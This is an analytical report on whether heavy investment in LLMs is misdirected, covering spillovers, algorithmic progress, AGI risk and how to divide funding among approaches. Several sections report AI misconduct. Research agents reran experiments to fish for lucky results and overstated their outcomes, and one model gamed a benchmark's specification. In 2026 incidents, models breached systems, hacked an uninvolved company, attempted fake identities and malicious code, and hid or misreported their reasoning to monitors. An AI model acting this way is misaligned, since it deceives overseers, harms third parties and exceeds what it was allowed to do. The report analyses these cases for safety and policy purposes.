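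The nearest thing to such a failure so far is probably GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model yet. Developers measure the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, by its pretraining loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. 机器之心 gives OpenAI's figures for three models, along with their scores on AECI, an index that Anthropic computes from many tests:

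| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was much better than GPT-4o at predicting text and gained ten points. OpenAI's o3 was barely better at predicting text, but it was trained with far more reinforcement learning and gained 22. This is useful evidence for someone like Silver, who is betting on reinforcement learning, and a small company couldn't have afforded to produce it.

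OpenAI published the loss figures in November 2026, 21 months after it released GPT-4.5. Outsiders could learn the main lesson much earlier by comparing the models' test scores, though not the details. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers rarely share this kind of data. He published his own company's figures in reply to OpenAI's.

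When a company does explain an expensive mistake, other developers can change course within months. In 2022 DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and concluded that the largest models of the time had too many parameters for the amount of text they learned from. Their Chinchilla model had a quarter as many parameters as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, and learned from more than four times as much text. It used about the same amount of computing and did better on most tests. Other developers soon trained their models on more text. However, the people who gained from this were almost all working on LLMs, and the finding was no use to someone building a system out of logical rules.

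Failures often go unreported even where nobody has a trade secret to protect. Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits followed 221 social science experiments and found in 2014 that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results, mainly because researchers never wrote the null results up. A similar count would be hard to do for AI companies because outsiders can't list the experiments they ran. Staff who change jobs take some knowledge of failures with them, which probably helps a well-funded rival more than a university.

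### Methods that travel

Google researchers designed the transformer for translation. Its central mechanism, attention, lets the model process each word in a sentence using the other words most relevant to it. *Artificial Intelligence as Monism* (Hassani, 2026) gives protein research as an example of how such methods can be useful in other fields. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Amino acids far apart on the chain may touch once it folds, much as the first word of a long sentence may depend on the last. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 used attention to help find such pairs, and in 2020 it predicted most of the shapes in an international contest about as accurately as laboratory measurements.

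This is good evidence that methods developed for one problem can help with another, but poor evidence for spending huge sums. The inventors of the transformer trained their best version in 2017, before the LLM boom, in three and a half days on eight graphics chips. DeepMind also had to add a great deal to build AlphaFold 2. For instance, the system repeatedly adjusts what it has inferred about each pair of amino acids so that the distances among any three can form a triangle, as they must in a real molecule.

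The ESM-2 models are a better argument for the money, because scaling itself carried over from language to proteins. Researchers at Meta trained them to fill in missing amino acids, much as some language models learn to fill in missing words. The largest had 15 billion parameters. The training task included no information about proteins' shapes, but larger models learned more about them. By 2023 the researchers had used ESM-2 to predict the shapes of more than 600 million proteins, less accurately than AlphaFold 2 but much faster.

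Biology isn't a route to AGI, so approaches that compete with LLMs are more relevant cases. V-JEPA 2, a world model that Meta released in 2025 while LeCun was still there, is built from transformers and learned from more than a million hours of video. Program search, Chollet's preferred approach, has gained even more directly from LLMs. In June 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each of Chollet's puzzles and used each puzzle's worked examples to choose among them. He solved half of a public set of puzzles this way, about ten times GPT-4o's score on similar puzzles when it answered directly.

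A trained LLM can be the starting point for a different method. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, but 机器之心 reports that their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5. The later training added abilities to a model that was no better at predicting text. Bengio and colleagues also found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. If one of those techniques eventually matters more than the LLM underneath it, the spending on LLMs will have paid for the models that people used to develop it.

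Hassani also warns that a shared method can become a monoculture, like a single crop that one disease can wipe out. A world model built from transformers benefits from years of work on LLMs, but it also inherits any flaw in transformers. The approaches that benefit most from LLM work are therefore the least useful as backups if transformers have such a flaw. An approach based on quite different principles, such as a new theory of how to reason with rules, benefits very little from that work.

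### AI that does AI research

The largest spillover might come from LLMs that can do research themselves. If an LLM could find a better approach to AGI, then money spent on LLMs would have helped produce that approach, even if LLMs could never reach AGI.

In InnovationEval, Owen and Bye's test of this, a model must invent a new training method on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

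On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and part of its score came from repeated runs. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%, and even that seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although its write-up claimed one.

Both models reran almost identical experiments, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the network. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. If reports like these became common, it would be harder to learn from failures, because readers would have to repeat the work to find out that a method had failed.

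Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without identifying it as SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so the models had difficulty with more than coming up with ideas. But the test covers only one human invention, and 3,000 hours of chip time costs only thousands of dollars, so a company could run thousands of such attempts.

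In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the original authors to review the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same ways. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that members of the team had recorded their predictions before the runs. Two papers are a small sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own way of answering the questions, but they were also best placed to spot a mistake.

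Agents do better at improving what they can measure. In one contest, they must train a small image-recognition network to 94% accuracy on a single chip as quickly as possible. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* found that Claude Fable 5 was the best of three models at both the task and exploiting its loopholes.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how much a model helps people. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The speed-up over working without AI could be larger, since the comparison was with an earlier model. The study was a pilot with one well-defined task, and most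 research is less well defined.

These results roughly fit the developers' own descriptions. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is well behind them at choosing goals. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Anthropic thinks Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm changes, but the critics think AGI requires a paradigm change. Claude's limits may not last, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

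A rival approach can still benefit from AI that doesn't have brilliant ideas. Suppose its researchers spend 60% of their time on programming and running experiments, and AI agents make that part three times as fast. A year's work then takes 40% + 20% = 60% of a year. The group could lose two-fifths of its people to LLM companies and still get as much done, provided the ones who left weren't the only ones with good ideas.

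This kind of help could also make up for a lack of software, which Hooker found had held neural networks back. Genewein and colleagues mention a case in which AI helped translate a program of about 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. A small group with an unusual method could now have tools that once required a large community to build. The group would still have to check them, and agents probably work best on the kind of code they have seen most often, which favours popular approaches.

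Rivals can't always use the best models either. OpenAI's terms of use have for years barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. By November 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on AECI, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 million today would cost about $1,000 in five years, and even a poorly funded research group could afford help as good as today's best models provide.

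### How much of the recent progress did money buy?

If most recent progress came from methods that need less computing, much of the spending on computers might seem unnecessary.

The contribution of methods is hard to measure because tests go out of date before anyone can compare many years of models on them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) solves this by scoring every model's ability and every test's difficulty on the same scale. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models whose tests overlap with both. Ho and colleagues also compared ability with the computing used in training. Epoch AI's summary concludes that each year developers need about one-sixth as much computing as the year before to reach the same ability.

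Genewein and colleagues divide growth into three parts that multiply. Each year hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as many dollars, and methods make each unit of computing go three to six times as far. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which allows a rough division of the credit:

| Source of growth | Share if methods improve 3-fold a year | Share if methods improve 6-fold a year |
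|---|---|---|
| Better hardware | 17% | 13% |
| More spending on hardware | 38% | 29% |
| Better methods | 45% | 58% |

According to 机器之心, Kaplan gives methods even more credit, saying that they have dominated the growth of models' abilities in recent years and that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, notes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning.

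A training run of that size would cost about $140 million, assuming it took 70 million hours of Nvidia H100 time at $2 an hour, with the chips working at 40% of their top speed. AMI Labs could pay for seven such runs with the $1 billion it raised. Ten would cost only about a seventh of the $9.74 billion Anthropic spent on research and development in the first half of 2026.

Much of the rest went to working out what to do in those runs. Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and producing artificial training data. Suppose a company tests 100 ideas for making training cheaper, at $1 million each. Three of them work, and each cuts the cost of training by 30%, so a final run that would have cost $100 million now costs about $34 million. That figure leaves out the $100 million the company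 spent on tests to find those three ideas.

Some ideas also look useless until somebody tries them on a large model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for a "mixture of experts", a network that uses only some of its parts for each token. It might make a run of 10²⁰ calculations only 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A laboratory that could afford only the smaller run might well drop the idea.

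Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found smaller gains at a small scale, which fits this. They combined published training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ calculations, a ten-millionth of Kaplan's figure. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these raised efficiency about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below other estimates of three- to sixfold a year. The small scale may not be the only reason for the lower result, since Patel and Han used only public methods and left out reinforcement learning. They also argue that research on models was valuable mainly because it made it possible to use more computing, since very large training runs tend to break down without it.

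The split between gains from data and gains from models affects how much other approaches benefit. Better filtering of web pages produced most of the gain, but it doesn't help a rival approach that learns from video. That rival can use many of the improvements to models, such as more stable ways of adjusting parameters. Improvements to models amount to only about 24% a year at this scale, though they might be worth more in larger networks.

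Some spending on computing did make up for poor methods. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to match an existing model falls 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter objected that the estimate depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of computing to compensate for inefficient methods. Even then, the money wasn't all lost, because Meta published Llama's parameters, and researchers who could never have paid to train such a model could study it and build on it.

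None of these figures shows what would have happened with less money. Computing and methods improved together, at fairly steady rates, so their effects are hard to separate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that investment in computing also produces better methods. If they are right, some of the progress that the table credits to methods is also due to money, and a crash that stopped companies from buying computers would eventually slow the supply of new ideas, especially those that need large experiments. Most of the well-funded rivals to LLMs also depend on such ideas.

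## Whether slower progress towards AGI is a harm

A later date for AGI could be a benefit, although this report has so far counted it as a loss. AGI could be catastrophic, for instance if a system more capable than people pursued goals its developers never intended and nobody could stop it. Alignment researchers work on giving AI systems the intended goals. If they need more time, a boom that delays AGI by funding dead ends does some good by accident.

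### Speed, delay and the kind of AGI

People who want AGI soon point to its potential benefits. Shah and colleagues, whose paper is mostly about the dangers, think AI could raise living standards across the world, improve healthcare and speed up science. A delay postpones all of that. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AGI would prevent half of those deaths, so that 30 million more people die for each year it is delayed. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a year's delay would save lives on average if it cut the chance of AGI killing everyone by more than about 0.4 percentage points. For anyone who also counts future generations, a smaller cut would justify the delay.

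A one-year delay helps only if safety researchers use the time to learn how to make AGI safer. Otherwise, it causes 30 million deaths without any benefit.

Companies also hurry because they fear each other. In a warning reported by Fortune (2026) in September, an AI researcher said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

Support for a slowdown grew quickly in 2026, including inside the companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes a July statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Its signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown now. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling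 at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). State lawmakers who had led the passage of AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026).

These proposals need the laboratories to agree because, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains, each thinks it would lose too much by slowing down alone. A shortage of money would slow them all without an agreement, though it would probably shrink their safety teams too.

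Most people who call for a slowdown are afraid of LLMs because LLMs work. They have no reason to welcome the spending as harmless waste. To do that, someone has to believe both that AGI is dangerous and that LLMs won't lead to it:

| | AGI would probably be safe | AGI could be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| **LLMs can reach AGI** | the money brings a benefit closer | the money brings a danger closer |
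| **LLMs cannot reach AGI** | the money does harm if it slows the right approach | the money buys time if it slows the right approach |

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, predicts in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that AGI will come from "brain-like" AI, which would learn in roughly the way the human cortex does. Nobody yet knows how the cortex learns. Byrnes feels strongly that AGI should come later rather than sooner, because work on alignment is nowhere near ready.

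Byrnes also cares a great deal about which kind of AI comes first. He thinks a brain-like system would be far more likely to deceive people than an LLM, because it would get its ability from planning and pursuing rewards, while LLMs get most of theirs from imitating human writing. When the podcaster Liron Shapira pressed him in early 2026 for the probability of catastrophe, he reluctantly said 90%.

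LeCun and Byrnes disagree about which kind of AGI would be safer. LeCun argues that a system which plans its actions to meet explicit objectives could have safety rules built into those objectives, and would be easier to control than an LLM. Claims like this worry Byrnes, who complains that researchers who want to replace LLMs describe their work with words like "controllability" and "robustness", and so turn public campaigns against LLMs into support for what he considers the most dangerous research in the field. He thinks these researchers are sincere but mistaken. If he is right, persuading funders to abandon LLMs could do more harm than letting them keep funding LLMs.

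### Computers waiting for an idea

Money spent on a dead end looks safe because it doesn't produce AGI. But it does produce computers, and these could create an overhang: resources already in place that a new method could exploit at once. Levin and Maas describe a scenario in which AGI needs one last theoretical discovery, perhaps from mathematics or brain science, that costs almost nothing to apply. Today's spending could lead to it as follows:

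1. Companies build enormous data centres for LLMs, but LLMs fall short of AGI.
2. The data centres keep running, because customers still find LLMs useful.
3. Somebody discovers the missing idea, possibly with only a few chips.
4. The owners of the data centres apply it on a huge scale within months, because they don't have to build anything first.
5. Governments and safety researchers have only those months to prepare.

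A boom in LLMs could delay the discovery of an idea that AGI needs and still bring AGI sooner, with less warning. Suppose, using invented dates, that without a boom somebody would find the idea in 2045 and the industry would then need eight years to build enough computers to use it, so AGI would arrive in 2053. A boom draws away some of the people who would have found the idea, so nobody finds it until 2050. But by then the computers already exist, so AGI arrives in 2051, two years earlier than without the boom and with one year of warning instead of eight.

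Byrnes expects a more abrupt transition. He thinks brain-like AI would need between zero and 30 person-years of further research to go from first doing anything impressive to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially everything. That might take two years at most, and possibly no time. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast about LLMs, in which the same step takes millions of person-years.

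He thinks the learning method behind the human brain must be fairly simple, because one brain design, which evolution changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, turned out to be capable of farming, science and rocketry. LLMs became useful early in their development because they had human text to imitate. A system that learns without imitating would be unimpressive for most of its development, much as AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, had to improve from random moves. By the time such a system could do intellectual work that LLMs can't, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. They could then make it larger and faster, and copy it.

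Byrnes also guesses that training a brain-like AGI would take a thousandth of the computing used for LLMs in 2022. He cites an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ calculations for GPT-4, so his guess comes to about 2 × 10²². A commenter on his post put the price of 3 × 10²³ calculations at roughly $200,000 in 2025. At that price, the training would cost about $13,000.

If the new method is cheap enough for thousands of groups to afford, the LLM boom makes little difference to whether somebody can build AGI. The data centres would matter afterwards, because they could run a vast number of copies. LLM spending does most to make AGI arrive suddenly if the method needs far more computing than a small group could buy, but no more than the large companies already own.

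### How sudden could it be?

Levin and Maas themselves think it would be "quite surprising" if AGI arrived through a single cheap discovery, because the most comparable projects, such as the Apollo programme and the Human Genome Project, all needed large-scale engineering. Shah and colleagues add that sudden large jumps are rare in any technology that many people are trying to improve. The work divides into many smaller problems, and solving one still leaves the others holding back the whole. But they accept that this pattern might not hold if the paradigm changes, which is the case Byrnes is worried about, so past experience is least informative there.

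New methods also usually need years of tuning. One commenter replied to Byrnes that somebody could explain the core of modern LLMs in about 30 pages, yet researchers took years to get from there to today's models. The commenter expected weaker versions of a new approach to come first, perhaps combined with LLMs. Go programs also took many years to get from the level of ordinary players to that of the best. The commenter estimated that even with AlphaZero's method, going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one probably takes 30 to 300 times as much computing.

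Another commenter argued that evolution keeps a change only if it is useful straight away. The brain's method must therefore consist of parts that each helped on their own, so people who copy it should pass through useful intermediate stages. A third commenter replied that somebody who copies a modern steam engine one part at a time may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place, even though engineers developed the engine gradually. Either could be right, depending on the order in which researchers discover the parts.

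The need for tuning is a good objection to Byrnes's figure of 30 person-years but a weaker one to the overhang in general. If the idea in the example above also needed eight years of tuning, AGI would arrive in 2058 with the boom and in 2053 without it. The boom would then have delayed AGI by five years without shortening the warning. But a company with enough spare computers can use a method before anyone has made it efficient. The commenter who stressed tuning expected somebody to run a wasteful early version on a large cluster more than a year before it could run on a gaming chip, and added that this could go faster if the data centres from the LLM boom were "still just lying around".

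Byrnes uses the Riemann hypothesis to answer people who doubt that a much better method exists because somebody would have found it by now. This mathematical problem was still open in 2025 despite a $1 million prize. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician has since presented a proof with the help of an unreleased Claude model. This fits Byrnes's point that a hard problem can go unsolved for a long time and then be solved. It fits less well with his prediction that LLMs will help to find the next paradigm only in the way that search engines and programming tools do. Models have so far done badly when Epoch asked them to invent training methods. But if they get better at it, money for LLMs will bring closer the kind of AI that Byrnes wants to delay.

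He has conceded a little on this. He told Liron Shapira that if he had made a firm prediction, he would probably have been surprised by how much LLMs can do. He also no longer says that LLMs will plateau, only that they will never match people in some abilities. He encourages others to work on the safety of LLMs in case he is wrong.

### An approach that works but is hard to make safe

An approach to AGI can also be flawed because nobody knows how to make it safe. An unsafe approach does no harm by failing, so funding it is worse the more likely it is to reach AGI first. This is the reverse of the usual complaint, that money is wasted on approaches that fail. Suppose AGI built from LLMs would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and AGI built in some other way a 10% chance. If LLMs have a 10% chance of getting there first, they add two percentage points to the overall risk. If they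 have an 80% chance, they add 16.

There is now a good deal of evidence that LLMs are hard to control. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists several incidents from the summer of 2026. During testing, OpenAI's agents breached the company's systems and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

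The 19 actions took place in tests of hacking ability, where testers want a model to break into computers, so they are a poor guide to how often a model would do such things in ordinary work. But the models went beyond what the testers had allowed, and Hugging Face was a real company with no part in the test. OpenAI paused some of its model development in response. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it also held back its next model, Astra, after finding that the model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. OpenAI released Astra in September.

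The stronger models that the companies have not released seem to be worse. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. One cause was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing a test even if it cheats. Another was that some models had begun to hide their reasoning or misreport it to the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

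The sources were anonymous, so it is hard to tell how common these views are. But people who own shares in an AI company have little to gain by saying that its best product is too dangerous to sell. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. If so, investors' money can create a danger even when it never leads to a product.

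LLMs have also been more obedient than some pessimists expected. Liron Shapira, who still fears a catastrophe, said in early 2026 that coding agents had changed his mind a little. They worked for a while, did what he wanted and then waited for the next instruction, which he had expected to be much harder to achieve. He said this before the incidents of the summer, but they don't contradict it, because a model can be obedient in ordinary work and still cheat when a task is very hard and it has learned that only success counts.

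To show that LLMs are flawed in this sense, though, a critic needs a safer alternative, and the best-funded rivals aren't obviously safer. Silver's company relies even more than LLM developers do on reinforcement learning, which is one of the main sources of the safety problems. LeCun's world models make their predictions in an abstract form, so there might be no written reasoning to monitor. The evidence from 2026 therefore supports slowing down the whole field more than it supports moving money from LLMs to these rivals.

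### Safety research and a change of approach

A delay is most valuable if safety researchers use it to study the kind of AI that eventually arrives. Nearly all of them now study LLMs. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think LLMs are on a continuous path to superintelligence. When he opened the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, he had to scroll past 20 posts to find one that didn't depend on LLMs in some way. Money for LLMs can thus displace safety research on other approaches as well as the approaches themselves. If LLMs are a dead end, the LLM boom may delay AGI while most safety researchers study the wrong systems.

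Shah and colleagues base Google DeepMind's safety plan on the assumption that the current paradigm will continue. They write that if progress stalled, the plan would lose much of its relevance, but so would the dangers it is meant to prevent. If a new paradigm replaced the current one, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach. They also rely on abilities growing fairly smoothly as developers add computing and research, because this lets them test each safety method on a weaker system before they need it for a stronger one. A sudden change of paradigm could take away both the methods and the time to replace them.

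Some parts of the plan would probably still work. One is to treat an AI system like an employee who might be a traitor, by limiting what it can access and recording what it does. This makes sense for almost any system that runs on a company's computers, although Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train brain-like AI, and many of them wouldn't take such precautions. Tests for dangerous abilities would work less well. If a system keeps learning after its release, it might be unable to do something dangerous when tested in March but learn how by June. Methods for reading a model's internal calculations depend even more on how the model works.

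The recent essay *Shouldn’t we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?* concludes that most spending on safety should wait. The essay argues that somebody who correctly feared nuclear weapons in the 1890s could have done almost nothing to prevent an accidental explosion, because nobody knew how such a bomb would work. By the 1940s people could do a great deal. It therefore recommends spending no more than a few million dollars at first, on academic research into whether AGI would be dangerous at all, and increasing the sum as evidence accumulates.

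The plan works only if there is enough time between learning how to build AGI and having it. Six and a half years passed between the discovery of fission and the first nuclear test. Byrnes, who also thinks LLMs won't lead to AGI, expects two years at most for AGI. He so draws the opposite conclusion and wants safety research on the next paradigm to begin while that paradigm still looks irrelevant. Funding also takes time to produce research, since a new field needs trained people. A funder who waits for clear evidence might find nobody ready to use the money.

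It is harder to say how much safety research on today's models would teach us about a different kind of AI. If governments had spent a hundred times as much on the safety of expert systems in the 1980s, they would probably have learned very little about controlling LLMs. A safety method based on a wrong theory might even make a different kind of system more dangerous. But if we can learn nothing about AGI from today's models, it isn't obvious why the basic AI research that sceptics prefer would help us prepare for it either.

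Safety research on one kind of AI has carried over to another in at least one clear case. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs that weren't language models to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips they preferred. OpenAI later used the same method to make its language models follow instructions, and it became a central part of ChatGPT. A warning from 2016 also applies to LLMs. OpenAI described a program that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game but scored more by going round in circles and hitting the same targets repeatedly. LLMs now exploit flaws in their tests in much the same way. Both the older programs and the LLMs were neural networks trained with reinforcement learning. Some rivals to LLMs would be too, so safety research on LLMs may well be useful for them. It would probably be much less useful for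 a system built from logical rules.

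## Whether spreading the money works better

A funder who can't tell which approach will reach AGI can fund more than one. Goertzel and colleagues report that several of the researchers at AGI-09 recommended giving modest sums to a variety of groups with different approaches, instead of a large sum to a "Manhattan Project" type of crash programme.

Spreading money over many approaches may leave each one with too little to make progress, and most of the money will go to approaches that don't work. Whether spreading works better than concentrating depends mostly on how unsure the funder is about which approaches will work and how easily the funder can move money later.

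### Five approaches and one budget

Suppose, with invented numbers, that exactly one of five approaches can reach AGI. The favourite has a 60% chance of being the right one, and each of the other four has a 10% chance. The right approach needs K = $10 billion of work, and the funder has B = $5 billion a year. With the whole budget, the right approach would take K/B = 2 years to succeed. With a smaller yearly budget b, it would take K/b years.

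The funder wants the lowest expected time, which is the average over the five possibilities, weighted by their probabilities:

**expected time = p₁K/b₁ + p₂K/b₂ + p₃K/b₃ + p₄K/b₄ + p₅K/b₅**

An extra dollar a year for one approach shortens the expected time by pK/b². The division is best when an extra dollar would shorten the expected time equally whichever approach received it, so p/b² has to be the same for every approach. Each budget should therefore be proportional to the square root of the approach's probability. The square roots of 0.6 and 0.1 are about 0.775 and 0.316, so the favourite gets 38% of the money and each rival gets 15.5%.

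| Favourite's share | Each rival's share | Expected time | If the favourite is right | If a rival is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 15.5% | 4.16 K/B (8.3 years) | 5.3 years | 12.9 years |
| 20% | 20% | 5 K/B (10 years) | 10 years | 10 years |
| 60% | 10% | 5 K/B (10 years) | 3.3 years | 20 years |
| 96% | 1% | 40.6 K/B (81 years) | 2.1 years | 200 years |

Dividing the money in proportion to the probabilities works no better on average than dividing it equally. Putting 96% on the favourite is the best division only for a funder who is about 99.96% sure of it. Smaller errors of judgement cause much less delay. The square-root division would take 14% longer than the best one if all five approaches were equally likely, and 20% longer if the favourite's true chance were 90%.

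A funder might care about meeting a deadline as well as about the average. A funder who needs AGI within five years should avoid the square-root division, because even the favourite would take slightly longer than that. Putting 96% of the money on the favourite gives a 60% chance of success by then, while giving 40% each to the favourite and one rival gives a 70% chance.

The AGI-09 respondents also thought that integrating several approaches was better than relying on one. If AGI needed $10 billion of work on each of the five approaches, it would have to wait for the slowest. Dividing the money equally would then be fastest, taking ten years, while the 96% division would take 200 years.

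In this example, funding the favoured approach doesn't draw anyone away from its rivals. The example therefore shows only that concentrated money could do more good elsewhere, not that it delays AGI.

### Changing course later

In the table, the funder fixes the shares at the start and never changes them. This is unrealistic, and it makes spreading look better than it is. Suppose the first $500 million of work on any approach shows whether it can succeed. The funder can then put the whole budget into the most promising approach and, each time one fails, move it to the next most promising. AGI then arrives after 2.1 years on average, about a quarter of the best time in the table. Testing all five at once and then backing the winner takes 2.4 years.

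But somebody has to find or train people who know the next approach. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* examines the practical difficulties of moving scientists between methods, and so stresses well-planned training and recruitment. The one-at-a-time plan needs one switch on average. If a switch takes more than about four months, testing all the approaches at once is faster. If it takes five years, roughly the length of a doctorate, the one-at-a-time plan takes 7.1 years. A small grant that keeps a few people working on a rival approach can therefore be worth much more than the results they produce in the meantime.

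The favourite approach may also never clearly fail, as could happen with LLMs. If the funder learns nothing until the full $10 billion is spent, funding the approaches one at a time takes nine years with five-year switches, slightly longer than the best fixed division. If the funder never switches, despite disappointing results, there is a 40% chance that AGI never arrives.

The case for concentrating the money is stronger if an approach needs a minimum amount of funding to make any progress. Suppose that minimum is $1 billion a year. Equal shares give each approach exactly that, but the square-root division gives each of the favourite's four rivals only $775 million, so they make no progress. If the minimum is $1.5 billion, the funder can support only three approaches at a time, with an 80% chance that one of them is right. If it is above $2.5 billion, the funder can support only one at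 a time and should start with the favourite.

### When scientists should disagree

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem, how to divide researchers rather than money among competing approaches. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. They all use X-rays because they agree that X-rays offer each chemist the better chance. But only the models would have worked, so they still haven't found the structure. Each chemist made a reasonable choice, but someone who could assign chemists to methods would have had some of them build models.

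In Kitcher's simpler version, n people working on a method have a chance p(1 − e^(−rn)) of success. Here p is the chance with unlimited workers, and r is how quickly extra workers help. He assumes that the two methods can't both succeed. The best number to put on the better method, out of N people, is then:

**n = N/2 + (ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2r**

If this is more than N, everyone should use the better method. Suppose there are 100 chemists, the methods have maximum chances of 50% and 40%, and r is 0.1. The best division is 51 to 49, which gives the chemists an 89% chance of finding the structure, compared with 50% if they all choose the better method.

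Kitcher found that selfish chemists may divide themselves between two methods better than high-minded ones. If they only want a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, some will move to the less crowded method to improve their odds. In this example they split about 56 to 44, which is almost as good as the best division.

Ambition is less effective at spreading researchers across methods when the rival method looks weak. With chances of 60% and 10% and r at 0.05, the best division is 68 to 32. But a chemist who stays with the crowd has about a 0.60% chance of the prize, and the first to leave would have only 0.49%, so nobody leaves. Most investors see LLMs and their less popular rivals as closer to this case.

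Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass, where the first few workers achieve little and progress speeds up once enough have joined. If each method needs less than half the workforce to reach its full potential, the ruler should support both fully. If the better method could use everybody, the ruler should send everybody to it. Prize-seekers can get stuck on one method, because one person who leaves can't make the other method work. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who moves the whole group to the other method. Founders such as Silver and LeCun, who can raise $1 billion and hire a team at once, play a similar role in AI.

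Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg doubt that competition for credit divides scientists among projects so well. According to the project summary *Division of Cognitive Labor*, slightly weakening two of the model's main assumptions changes its behaviour completely. One of these is that scientists know how many others are working on each project, but AI companies keep much of that information secret.

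In the philosopher Kevin Zollman's computer models, scientists repeatedly try one of two treatments and share the results with some of their colleagues. One treatment works 50% of the time and the other 50.1%. If everybody sees every result, a run of bad luck can lead the whole group to abandon the better treatment. Groups with fewer connections take longer to agree but more often agree on the right answer, because a few people keep testing the unpopular treatment. Zollman concludes that a field should maintain diversity for a while and then give it up.

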